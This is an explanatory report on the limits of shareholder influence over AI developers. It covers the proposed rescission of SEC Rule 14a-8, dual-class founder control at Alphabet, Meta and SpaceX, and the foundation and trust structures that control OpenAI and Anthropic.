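# Limits of investor influence over AI developers: dual-class shares, private ownership and public-benefit structures

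## How investors influence companies, and who controls the AI developers

Pension funds, insurers and asset managers own shares in most of the world's large listed companies, including several that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, shareholders elect a company's directors, who oversee its managers. Investors practise stewardship when they use their rights and influence as owners to change how a company operates. They have long done this over executive pay and climate change, and some now press AI developers on safety, human rights and board oversight. Their influence depends on who holds the votes, and at most of the leading developers, outside investors hold too few to decide anything.

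### The tools of stewardship

Most stewardship starts with engagement, meaning direct dialogue between an investor and a company's managers or directors. No law entitles a shareholder to a meeting, and whatever the company agrees to in one is voluntary. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025) reports on the progress of a group of investors who had been contacting companies about ethical AI since 2022. Of 76 companies, 52 had responded in some way, though the quality of the responses varied widely.

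The vote on directors is the strongest right that an ordinary share carries. State corporate law grants it, and the result binds the company. But most elections have exactly as many candidates as seats, and under Delaware's default rule an unopposed nominee wins with even a single vote, however many shareholders withhold theirs. Many large companies have moved to a majority standard, but a director who falls short usually offers to resign, and the board can decline. To be sure of removing a director, an investor has to nominate a rival and pay for a campaign, known as a proxy contest.

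A shareholder proposal is a resolution that a shareholder puts on the company's ballot. State law gives shareholders the right to raise business at a meeting, and a federal rule, Rule 14a-8, gives them the right to have the company print the proposal in its own voting materials. Most American proposals are advisory, or "precatory", so a board may ignore one that passes. Proposals to amend the bylaws can be binding, within limits. *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*, by Ising, Mueller and colleagues, illustrates these limits with a 2008 case. A union pension fund had proposed a bylaw requiring the software company CA to repay the costs of certain proxy contests. The Delaware Supreme Court held that shareholders could properly vote on such a bylaw, but that it would be unlawful because it could force directors to pay even when they judged that paying was against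 the company's interests.

Investors can also campaign publicly, through open letters or appeals to other shareholders to vote against a director. They need no special legal right to do so, though federal rules govern appeals for votes, and nobody is bound by a campaign's demands. One inexpensive way to make such appeals has been to file a notice on the public database of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Large shareholders who campaign in writing without collecting proxies must file these notices, and others used to file them voluntarily. SEC staff began objecting to the voluntary filings in January 2026, and the agency has since proposed abolishing the notices, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026).

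Court rulings in shareholder lawsuits are binding. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually accusing directors of breaching their duties, and any money recovered goes to the company. But shareholders must prove that a legal duty was breached, and courts give directors wide latitude over business decisions, so a strategy that investors consider reckless will rarely qualify.

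The remaining way to influence a company is to buy or sell its shares, which depends only on ownership. Selling listed shares transfers them to another investor and takes no money from the company, so it has an effect only if enough people sell to lower the share price and make new capital more expensive to raise. Buying newly issued shares gives an investor more leverage, because the company wants the cash and a large buyer can negotiate enforceable contract terms. At a private company, these terms may be the only protection an outside investor gets.

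Many of the investors who use these tools belong to the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported network that began in 2006. Its signatories adopt six voluntary principles, one of which commits them to be active owners and to bring environmental, social and governance issues into their ownership policies. This covers both voting and engagement, but PRI does not tell signatories how to vote. Its material on AI is closer to advice than to obligation. In a staff blog post, Thomas Abrams, who leads PRI's work on human rights and governance, suggests that investors ask companies which AI systems they use, which directors oversee them, how they track AI risks and how they check for harm to workers and communities. The post carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent PRI's view. Abrams's questions fit companies that use AI, such as banks and retailers, better than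 the laboratories that build it, and PRI (2026) aimed its June webinar on AI governance at "non-tech companies". In a later post, Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams go further and encourage investors to engage governments on AI policy and to weigh the risk of AI capacity being concentrated in a few developers.

### Why a diversified investor might care

Shareholders may have reason to oppose some actions that would raise an AI developer's value. The usual argument is that many of them are universal owners, investors so diversified that harm one company does to the wider economy lowers the value of their other holdings. Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, applies this argument to AI. Federated Hermes' *Stewardship 2026 Outlook* expects stewardship in general to focus more on such economy-wide risks.

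Suppose a developer makes up 4% of a pension fund's portfolio, and releasing a poorly secured model would raise the developer's value by 10%. That would add 0.4% to the fund's value. But if the release also led to cyberattacks that cut the value of the fund's other holdings by 0.5%, the fund would lose 0.48%, leaving it worse off overall. The fund therefore has a financial reason to oppose the release, even if it has no ethical objection. An investor holding only the developer's shares would still gain 10%.

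The argument is sound within limits, but it depends on how much of the portfolio the developer makes up. If the developer made up 20%, the rest would have to fall by more than 2.5% before the fund lost money. AI companies have become a large part of stock indices, so the most diversified investors now also depend heavily on AI companies' profits. The argument also doesn't cover harms that never affect asset prices. And it gives investors a motive but no legal claim. In 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against Meta's directors that rested on the idea that directors owe duties to shareholders as diversified investors. A universal owner therefore has to rely on persuasion or votes, and shareholder proposals have been the main way to do this, particularly for small and medium-sized investors.

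### How a proposal reaches the ballot

The SEC adopted the forerunner of Rule 14a-8 in 1942. Shareholders had a right to raise business at annual meetings, but most had stopped attending and voted by proxy, authorising someone else to cast their votes. A resolution raised from the floor therefore came too late to affect most votes. The rule let shareholders put resolutions in the proxy statement, which a company sends them before the meeting.

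To submit a proposal today, a shareholder must have held $25,000 of stock for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Each shareholder may submit one proposal of up to 500 words per meeting. The company must print the proposal and list it on the proxy card unless one of the rule's exclusions applies. For example, a company may leave out a proposal that deals with its ordinary business or repeats an earlier proposal that won too few votes.

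Until recently, companies that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal asked SEC staff whether they agreed, and the staff received more than 378 such requests in the 2025 season. In November 2025 the staff stopped answering most requests, and on 14 August 2026 they withdrew from the process completely (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*). Companies included a larger share of proposals after the November change. *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (IR Impact, 2026) cites a Reuters count in which 66% of known proposals had made it into proxy materials by mid-June, up from 59% a year earlier. Shareholders also filed six federal lawsuits over exclusions. The most likely explanation for the increase is that a staff letter had given companies some protection when they excluded a proposal, and without it many preferred to include the proposal rather than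 risk a lawsuit.

### The plan to rescind the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the SEC's authority under Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act and intrudes on state corporate law. Its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), also gives policy reasons: the original justifications have either not held up or matter less today, the rule makes a federal agency judge questions of state law, and it has discouraged states from writing their own rules. Ising and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, point out that ten proponents accounted for a substantial majority of the at least 802 proposals submitted in the 2025 season, and criticise many proposals for having little connection to shareholder value.

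Investors dispute the law and the economics. The advocacy group Better Markets told the SEC that decades of court rulings support the rule, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Investor advocates say SEC ignores courts* (2026). In *Lobby Day* (2026), the activist shareholder James McRitchie attacks the cost estimates. He reports that the SEC expects savings of about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, and puts no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. He counters with research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe that associates passing a governance proposal with a 1.3% abnormal rise in the share price.

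McRitchie is right that an analysis that counts costs but not benefits is a poor basis for a decision, and $49,000 is trivial for a company the size of Alphabet. But the share-price finding supports AI proposals less than it seems to, because it concerns governance proposals that pass. A request for a report on AI risks is a different kind of proposal, and at a company where the founder holds most of the votes, it will not pass without the founder's support.

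Without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a proposal under state law from the floor of the meeting. At present, a shareholder who gives notice, files separate proxy materials and sends them to holders of enough shares to carry the vote can in practice get the proposal onto the company's own proxy card, because the company must list it there if it wants to vote its proxies on it. Two unions got five proposals onto the ballot of the mining company Warrior Met Coal this way in 2024. The SEC wants to weaken this route as well, by amending Rule 14a-4(c). A company could then leave the proposal off its card, disclose how it intends to vote, and vote the proxies it holds that way, except those of shareholders who tick a box to forbid it.

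There is little state law on shareholder proposals. Delaware, where most US public companies are incorporated, has never settled whether advisory proposals are a proper subject for a shareholder vote. A 2025 Texas law lets eligible companies require proponents to have held $1 million or 3% of the voting shares, whichever is less, for six months. Proponents must also solicit holders of 67% of the voting power. The law is relevant to the AI developer xAI because its owner, SpaceX, is a Texas corporation.

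So far Delaware has only a draft response, the Corporation Law Council's *White Paper and Discussion Draft* (2026). The Council, whose lawyers propose most changes to the state's corporate statute, released it on 9 November. The draft would give shareholders a right to make advisory proposals if the SEC rescinds its rule. Companies worth at least $100 billion would have to accept up to three a year, those worth at least $50 billion up to two, and those worth at least $30 billion one. A single proponent would need $250,000 of stock, ten times the present threshold for someone who has held shares for a year, and a group of up to ten would need $1 million between them. If a company received more proposals than its limit, those backed by the largest holdings would go forward.

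The draft would give newly public companies a five-year grace period. On its face, this would protect Anthropic, a Delaware corporation that listed in November 2026, until late 2031 unless its charter set an earlier date. Another provision favours investors, because a company could opt out of the proposal system only if each class of voting stock agreed separately. A founder who controlled a company through one special class could therefore not opt out with that class's votes alone.

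In early December 2026 Rule 14a-8 is still in force. The comment period on its proposed rescission closed on 20 November, and a final vote could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings. *Delaware Gets into the Shareholder Proposal Game* (Hunter, 2026) reports that Delaware is consulting on its own rules until 8 January 2027 and aims to have them ready for the 2028 season. A quick rescission could therefore leave a year in which neither the federal rule nor a Delaware replacement applies. Experts told Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, that a court challenge could pause the rescission. Investor advocates worry more about the longer run. Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* reports their fear of a "race to the bottom" in which states compete to please managers.

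### Who controls each developer

Whatever happens to the rule, investors' influence through proposals and votes on directors depends on how many votes they can gather. Some companies have dual-class shares, where one class carries more votes per share than another. At Meta, this structure gives Mark Zuckerberg more than 61% of the votes with 14% of the economic interest, according to the sponsors of a proposal listed in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*. That makes him a controlling holder, who can decide ordinary shareholder votes alone. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

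| Developer | Listed? | Who controls it | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Yes | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Shares with extra votes |
| Meta | Yes | Founder Mark Zuckerberg | Shares with extra votes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Yes | Founder Elon Musk | Shares with extra votes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No controlling holder | One vote per share, widely spread |
| Amazon | Yes | No controlling holder | One vote per share, widely spread |
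| Anthropic | Yes, since November 2026 | Its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust elects a majority of directors; the founders share control with it |
| OpenAI | No | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The foundation's control of the for-profit company |

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 but remains private. A pension fund that wants to influence it has no vote at an annual meeting, which is the simplest way for stewardship to fail. Outside shareholders at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX can vote, but the founders' votes outweigh theirs. Anthropic's new shareholders are in a similar position, except that a trust with no financial stake in the company holds part of the power.

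Microsoft and Amazon have neither barrier. A majority of ordinary shareholders could pass any proposal about AI and, with more effort, replace the board. If proposals fail there, it is because other investors disagree or do not care enough to vote against management, and changing the share structure would not change that. The same may be true of outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta, but it is easy to overlook because the founders hold a majority of the votes.

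## Founder control through unequal votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

When a growing company sells shares to raise money, its founders normally lose some of their voting power. Dual-class shares prevent most of that loss. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the public can buy Class A shares with one vote each, while the founders keep Class B shares with ten votes each. The founders can therefore sell most of the company and still decide every ordinary vote.

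### The arithmetic of ten votes to one

Suppose a founder owns a fraction x of the shares, all with ten votes, and everyone else's shares carry one. The founder's share of the votes is then:

10x / (10x + 1 − x) = 10x / (1 + 9x)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs more than one-eleventh of the shares, about 9.1%, for a majority of the votes. A founder with 14% of the shares has about 62% of the votes.

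Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Mark Zuckerberg as holding 99.8% of Class B shares, which works out to 13.5% of all shares and gives him 60.8% of the votes. BlackRock, the largest outside holder listed, owns 7.2% of Class A shares and has 2.8% of the votes. Class B shares convert to Class A when sold, so selling would reduce Zuckerberg's voting power, but he could sell almost a third of his stake before losing his majority.

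Alphabet has a third class of shares, Class C, with no votes. Its June prospectus describes the three classes as identical except for voting (Alphabet, 2026). Class C makes up 45% of the company's shares, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have 52.7% of the votes through Class B shares that make up about 6% of all Alphabet shares.

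Alphabet's founders hold 52.7% of the votes, a thin majority that Class C shares protect because they carry no votes. Alphabet pays its staff partly in shares and uses only Class C for this. In June 2026 shareholders approved another 200 million Class C shares for staff pay, bringing the total that Alphabet has promised or can still award to about 1.02 billion. If the company had to issue all of these as Class A shares instead, the founders' share of the votes would fall to about 49%.

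Alphabet still sells some voting shares. The $90 billion it raised in June included a $20.7 billion offering of Class A and Class C shares, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026). But even if the whole offering had been Class A shares sold at around $300 each, it would have reduced the founders' voting power by only about 0.3 percentage points.

### The 2026 votes on equal voting

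In 2026, NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan asked both Alphabet and Meta to move to one vote per share, preferably by phasing out the extra votes within seven years. Both boards opposed the proposal, arguing that the present structure lets managers plan for the long term and that independent directors already protect other shareholders. The proposal received 31.1% of the votes at Alphabet and, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), 26.5% at Meta.

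Neither company publishes results by share class, so anyone who wants to know what outside shareholders thought has to estimate it. If s is the proposal's support and c is the controlling holder's share of the votes cast, then:

outside support = s / (1 − c)

The formula assumes that the controlling holder voted every share and voted against. At Meta, Zuckerberg's share of the votes cast (c) is about 69%, higher than his 60.8% of all votes because many outside shareholders did not vote. Dividing 26.5% by the remaining 31% gives outside support of about 85%. Using 60.8% for c would wrongly give 68%.

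The assumptions are safe at Meta because nearly every Class B share was present at the meeting and abstentions came to 8 million votes, compared with Zuckerberg's 3.4 billion. He also chairs the board that recommended voting no. The blog post *Meta AGM Results* does the same subtraction and reaches the same figure.

At Alphabet, the level of support for the proposal depends on whose votes are excluded. Without Page's and Brin's votes, support was about 79% among the remaining shareholders, including other insiders who hold Class B shares. If all Class B votes were cast against the proposal, excluding them puts support among Class A holders at about 96%. That is the maximum, because Class A support would be lower if any Class B holder supported the proposal or didn't vote. Even if every Class B holder except the founders had voted in favour, Class A support would still have been about 74%.

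The choice between excluding all Class B votes and excluding only the founders' votes matters more for the advisory vote on executive pay. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* reports that the pay programme would have lost without Class B votes, with 41% support. If only the founders' votes are removed, it narrowly passes with about 51%. Unlike the result on equal voting, the claim that outside shareholders rejected the pay programme therefore depends on how the other insiders voted.

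### The AI proposals

The table uses the same method for every AI-related proposal at the two meetings. Alphabet's totals include abstentions, which lowers its percentages very slightly.

| Company | Proposal | All votes cast | Without the founders | Without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | One vote per share | 26.5% | 85% | 85% |
| Meta | Report on data used for AI | 10.2% | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | Assessment of chatbot data use | 6.6% | 21% | 21% |
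| Alphabet | One vote per share | 31.1% | 79% | 96% |
| Alphabet | Report on data used for AI | 12.2% | 31% | 38% |
| Alphabet | Assessment of AI misinformation | 9.3% | 23% | 29% |
| Alphabet | AI oversight in audit committee charter | 3.7% | 9% | 11% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4% | 5% |

The best-supported AI proposal at both companies came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group. The group wanted an annual report on the risks of using improperly obtained data to build AI, what the company does about them and how it measures success. Meta's board answered that the company's privacy policy already explains which data it uses and that a board committee oversees the practice. Alphabet replied in its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) that it has an internal system that tracks the origin of the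 data behind its AI models, and a control that lets web publishers keep their sites out of Google's AI training.

In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its chatbots to personalise adverts and other content. Mercy Investment Services, a faith-based investor, and two co-sponsors proposed that the board oversee a published assessment of how the company handles this data and how users can opt out. The board replied that users can adjust their advert settings, and that Meta does not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics to target adverts.

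At Alphabet, the pension plan of the United Church of Canada wanted the audit committee's charter to cover AI and its effects on human rights. It complained that the company had removed human rights from two committee charters in October 2025. The board answered that all the directors oversee AI, with help from a risk and compliance committee created that month. Vancity Investment Management asked for an outside assessment of what more Alphabet could do about AI-generated falsehoods. The board cited its existing safeguards, including more than 350 adversarial testing exercises in 2025 and a watermark for AI-generated content. Inspire Investing wanted a report on whether Alphabet's water use served long-term shareholder value as its AI business grew. The board said it already published water figures for its data centres.

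Unequal votes defeated the equal-voting proposals, which a large majority of outside shareholders supported. The AI proposals would all have failed even without the founders' votes. At Meta, outside support for the AI data report would have had to rise by half for the proposal to pass. The belief that the AI proposals could not pass is a weak explanation for their low support, because shareholders knew that the equal-voting proposal could not pass either, and most of them voted for it anyway.

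Five of the six AI proposals were requests for a report or an assessment, and the sixth was a request to amend a committee charter. None would have limited what either company builds or releases.

Equal votes could still affect AI policy indirectly, because directors would then depend on outside shareholders for their seats. Meta's election of John Elkann, head of the investment company Exor, shows how weak that pressure is now. Elkann had attended at least 70% of board and committee meetings, short of the 75% that most other directors reached. *Meta AGM Results* estimates that his support was 44.6% without Zuckerberg's votes, compared with the official figure of 82.7%.

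### SpaceX's stronger terms

SpaceX listed in June 2026 with terms that protect its founder's control more firmly than those at Alphabet or Meta. Elon Musk held 85.1% of the votes, through 93.6% of Class B shares and 12.3% of Class A, according to the company's May filing (investingLive, *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control*, 2026). Other terms would keep him in control even if his share of the votes fell substantially.

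SpaceX's most important control provision lets Class B holders elect a majority of the directors on their own, according to the *S-1/A*, the company's listing document. Musk therefore only needs most of Class B to control the board, however small that class becomes, whereas Zuckerberg would lose his hold on Meta's board if his share of all votes fell far enough. Sen, Kerber and McGee explain that SpaceX's Class B shares convert to Class A when sold, which concentrates power among the remaining Class B holders, and that only Musk, his family and certain entities can receive new Class B shares.

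SpaceX's filing ties Musk's removal from his job to the votes he controls, so in practice only Musk can remove himself, according to To Vima's *SpaceX IPO is designed to keep Musk in absolute control*. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, calls the provision "not common" in Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Boards usually decide whether to dismiss a chief executive, and controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. Meta's directors could therefore, in principle, dismiss Zuckerberg before he replaced them, but SpaceX's directors could not do the same to Musk.

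SpaceX also uses an exemption that stock exchanges give to companies with a controlling shareholder. Under it, Musk does not have to appoint a board with an independent majority, or independent committees for nominations and pay, according to Fortune (2026). Independent directors hold seven of Alphabet's ten board seats and eleven of Meta's twelve.

Other terms restrict lawsuits. Shareholders with claims against SpaceX or its directors must go to binding arbitration, a private process that replaces the courts. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new* (2026) lists further restrictions, including bans on class actions and on combining separate cases. These bans may matter more than the arbitration requirement, because a shareholder who has lost $2,000 can't afford to pursue a securities claim alone, and a class action makes such a claim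 worth a lawyer's time.

SpaceX's arbitration bylaw doesn't cover derivative suits, but a separate bylaw requires anyone bringing one to own at least 3% of the stock. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* calculates that this is about $37 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Hardly any investor could afford such a stake, which makes this limit much harsher than the Texas threshold for shareholder proposals, a $1 million holding that a large pension fund can easily meet.

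### The case for founder control

The best-known academic defence of founder control is *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by the law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani. They consider a founder who believes a plan will earn more than the market expects but can't prove it to investors. If investors could replace the founder, they might do so before the plan paid off. Control prevents this, and the other shareholders gain too because they share in any profits. Goshen and Hamdani accept that a controlling holder can also exploit the other shareholders. They want the law to police such exploitation but leave business strategy to the founder.

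Alphabet's board similarly credits the company's share structure with insulating it from short-term pressure while it pursued large, risky projects, including its AI work. Over the three years to December 2025, Alphabet's shares returned 204%, a higher return than about 93% of the companies in the S&P 100. This supports the board's argument, but one company's success can't show that its voting structure was the cause. Microsoft and Amazon, which have one vote per share, have also invested in AI on a huge scale for years.

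The argument also depends on the founder still supplying the vision. Page and Brin no longer run Alphabet, as NorthStar pointed out, yet they keep their votes. The board replied that the two men remain closely involved in strategy as directors. The board's claim is weaker than Goshen and Hamdani's, which concerns an entrepreneur carrying out a plan.

Defenders of founder control also say that outside shareholders are too impatient. Meta lost $214 billion of market value in October 2025 when investors were alarmed by its AI spending. NorthStar cites the fall as evidence of poor governance, but a defender could also cite it as the kind of panic a founder needs protection from. The fall shows that traders can react sharply to a spending plan, but not that the shareholders who vote are short-sighted. Pension funds have obligations that run for decades, and in 2026 they and their allies wanted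 a seven-year phase-out and several reports on risk.

Insulation from shareholders can help or harm AI safety. A founder with a secure voting majority could delay a profitable model for safety reasons without fear of losing control of the company, or release it early over the objections of every other shareholder. The outcome depends on the founder's judgement, which unequal votes make very hard for anyone else to correct.

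A third defence is that buyers know the terms and accept them. SpaceX disclosed its terms, and institutional investors had warned before the sale that Class A buyers would have "little or no voice" in governance (Council of Institutional Investors, 2026). The shares still rose 67% above the offer price within three trading sessions. By 23 June they had fallen more than 20% from their peak, a decline that National Law Review (2026) attributes partly to a backlash over governance. Neither movement measures how much investors would have paid for SpaceX with equal votes.

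Investors also consent less fully than this defence suggests. Index funds buy whatever their index contains, whether or not their managers like the terms, and the terms can change after investors have bought. NorthStar says that Google's other shareholders opposed the creation of Class C, but insiders used their ten-vote shares to approve it.

### Control that never ends

Investors who accept founder control at a young company may still object to it twenty years later. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that the benefits of founder control tend to shrink over time, as the founder's special insight becomes less relevant, while its costs tend to grow. They add that founders have little reason to give up control even when doing so would make the company more valuable.

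Suppose equal votes would raise Meta's $1.5 trillion market value by 5%, or $75 billion. Zuckerberg's 13.5% stake would gain about $10 billion, and the other shareholders would gain about $65 billion. If control were worth more than $10 billion to him, he would keep it, even though shareholders as a whole would be worse off.

Research on company age broadly supports Bebchuk and Kastiel. In *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2019), Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found that young dual-class companies traded at a premium and were at least as efficient as young companies with equal votes. As they matured, their valuations declined, and they fell behind on profit margins, innovation and labour productivity. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste also found an early premium that faded in the years after listing. Companies choose their own voting structures,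 so these comparisons can't fully separate the effect of unequal votes from other differences between companies.

On this evidence, the case for founder control is weakest at Alphabet, which listed as Google in 2004, and at Meta, which listed in 2012. The case is stronger at SpaceX because it is newly listed, although the company is more than twenty years old and the research barely covers its additional protections. Alphabet's recent returns show that an average pattern need not hold for each company.

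The usual compromise is a sunset clause, which gives the founder control for a period and then converts all shares to one vote each. The Council of Institutional Investors recommends seven years. A seven-year limit starting at listing would have ended founder control at Google in 2011 and at Meta in 2019, and would end it at SpaceX in 2033. Other clauses take effect when the founder dies, leaves the company or sells below a set stake. These fit the argument about vision more closely, because control can last as long as the founder is there to supply that vision, but they could leave a founder in control for decades.

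A fixed date has the opposite weakness, because it could arrive halfway through a project that needs more time. Bebchuk and Kastiel would therefore let shareholders unaffiliated with the founder vote to extend the arrangement. That seems the fairest version, because a founder with a convincing plan could keep control by persuading the people whose money is at risk.

Investors have little chance of adding a sunset clause after a company has listed, because it would require a change to the company's charter. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders have enough votes to block such a change. Investors have more leverage before a listing, when the company still wants their money, but SpaceX found buyers for its shares without offering a sunset clause.

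## Control by a foundation or trust at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI and Anthropic, investors face a different obstacle from the ten-vote shares at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. A nonprofit foundation appoints every OpenAI director, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of Anthropic's. This control affects investors separately from OpenAI's private ownership and both companies' status as public benefit corporations, although accounts of the two companies often conflate the three. A company can have any one of them without the others.

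### Private status, public-benefit duties and outside control

A private company, whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange, need not publish quarterly accounts or put shareholders' proposals on a public ballot, and it can largely decide who buys its shares. Few pension funds are large enough to negotiate a stake directly, so they usually have to invest through a venture capital fund, whose manager then exercises the shareholder rights. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to disclose so little.

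Anthropic's listing shows how heavily disclosure depends on going public. In early October 2026, Anthropic had not published its trust agreement, so the pseudonymous blogger loops, in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), could only guess how shareholders might dissolve the trust. Anthropic filed the agreement with its listing documents later that month.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. This duty does not determine who elects the directors. For example, Veeva Systems, a listed software company, is a PBC whose shareholders elect the board in the ordinary way.

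Control by a foundation or trust does change who elects the directors, and a company can have it without being privately owned or a public-benefit corporation (PBC). A foundation holds most of the votes in the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, which is publicly listed and is not a PBC.

OpenAI has all three features, as Anthropic did until November 2026. If OpenAI lists too, its shareholders will be able to vote and will receive regular accounts, but the foundation will still choose the directors unless the company changes that too. OpenAI said in June that "it may be a while" before it lists, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

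### The OpenAI Foundation's power

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the company but controls it through the power to appoint and remove every director. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirmed this power. After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of the company and the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but it cannot appoint any directors.

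The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee nonprofits in their states, so they could set conditions for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. Under California's memorandum, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Another condition requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on questions of safety and security, which are the decisions most likely to cost shareholders money. Directors of a public benefit corporation would normally weigh shareholders' financial interests as well.

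Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, chief executive Sam Altman or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee acts as a check on that decision and has to step in if it disagrees.

Many of the people who would have to do this also have commercial responsibilities. Several Foundation directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. OpenAI has partly addressed this conflict. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board without a vote.

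The Foundation also has a 26% stake in OpenAI, which was worth $130 billion at the $500 billion valuation investors put on the company in October 2025. That money is meant for charity, but the Foundation would have less of it to spend if a delay lowered the value of its shares. This gives the Foundation a financial conflict of interest that Anthropic's trust does not have.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

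Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock. Only Class A was on sale in the offering.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
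| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Class F share separates control from ownership more completely than Meta's structure does. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's founders, unlike Zuckerberg, could give away 98% of their stock and keep control. New share issues also can't dilute the Class F vote.

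Class N stock keeps some of the largest investors out of general votes. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies also bought $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the listing. These companies have influence through their supply and financing contracts instead, though Zinner cautions that having contractual rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Class N shares generally become Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, and the buyer can then vote, but only within the 49.9% that all Class A holders share.

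By a rough count, Anthropic's seven founders hold about 57% of the general vote. The company's own Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, which implies some 17 billion shares in total. The fund, Amazon and Google together hold about a third of these, leaving around 11 billion in Class A. The founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, together 15% of the class. The 57% combines the votes from these shares with the Class F share.

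### A resolution and a board election

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic report every year on the dangers of its most capable models, and the founders vote their Class F share against it. The proposal would fail by 49.9% to 50.1% even if all Class A shareholders voted for it. Amazon, Google and the trust would have no say.

The founders could temporarily lose this power by disagreeing. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a proposal with 60% support among Class A holders would get 60% overall and pass. This will rarely happen while all seven founders remain, because seven yes-or-no votes always produce a majority. A deadlock would require an abstention or a departure that left an even number of founders.

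Anthropic's board has seven seats. Three are filled by a general vote, which the founders' votes decide. The trust fills the other four with its Class T share, although one of those seats needs additional approval. Outside shareholders therefore can't fill any seat without the founders' support. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Investors gained an annual vote when the company went public, but they lost the power to fill that seat themselves.

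The trust is entitled to choose a majority of the board, but it also has to fill its seats to have that majority. A director whom the trust had elected resigned in May 2026, and in early October loops found the seat still empty. The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with chief executive Dario Amodei able to break ties.

### Ending the founders' control or removing the trust

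The Class F share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Class A holders would then control the general vote and elect three directors. The trust would still elect four, because its share has no expiry date. Outside shareholders at Anthropic would therefore elect only a minority of the board, whereas those at Meta would take control of the company if its founder lost control.

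The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, so shareholders can't change the trust's membership either. Trustees serve one-year terms that the trust can renew without limit. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the original five. The other current trustees are national security expert Richard Fontaine, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was vacant at the time of the listing.

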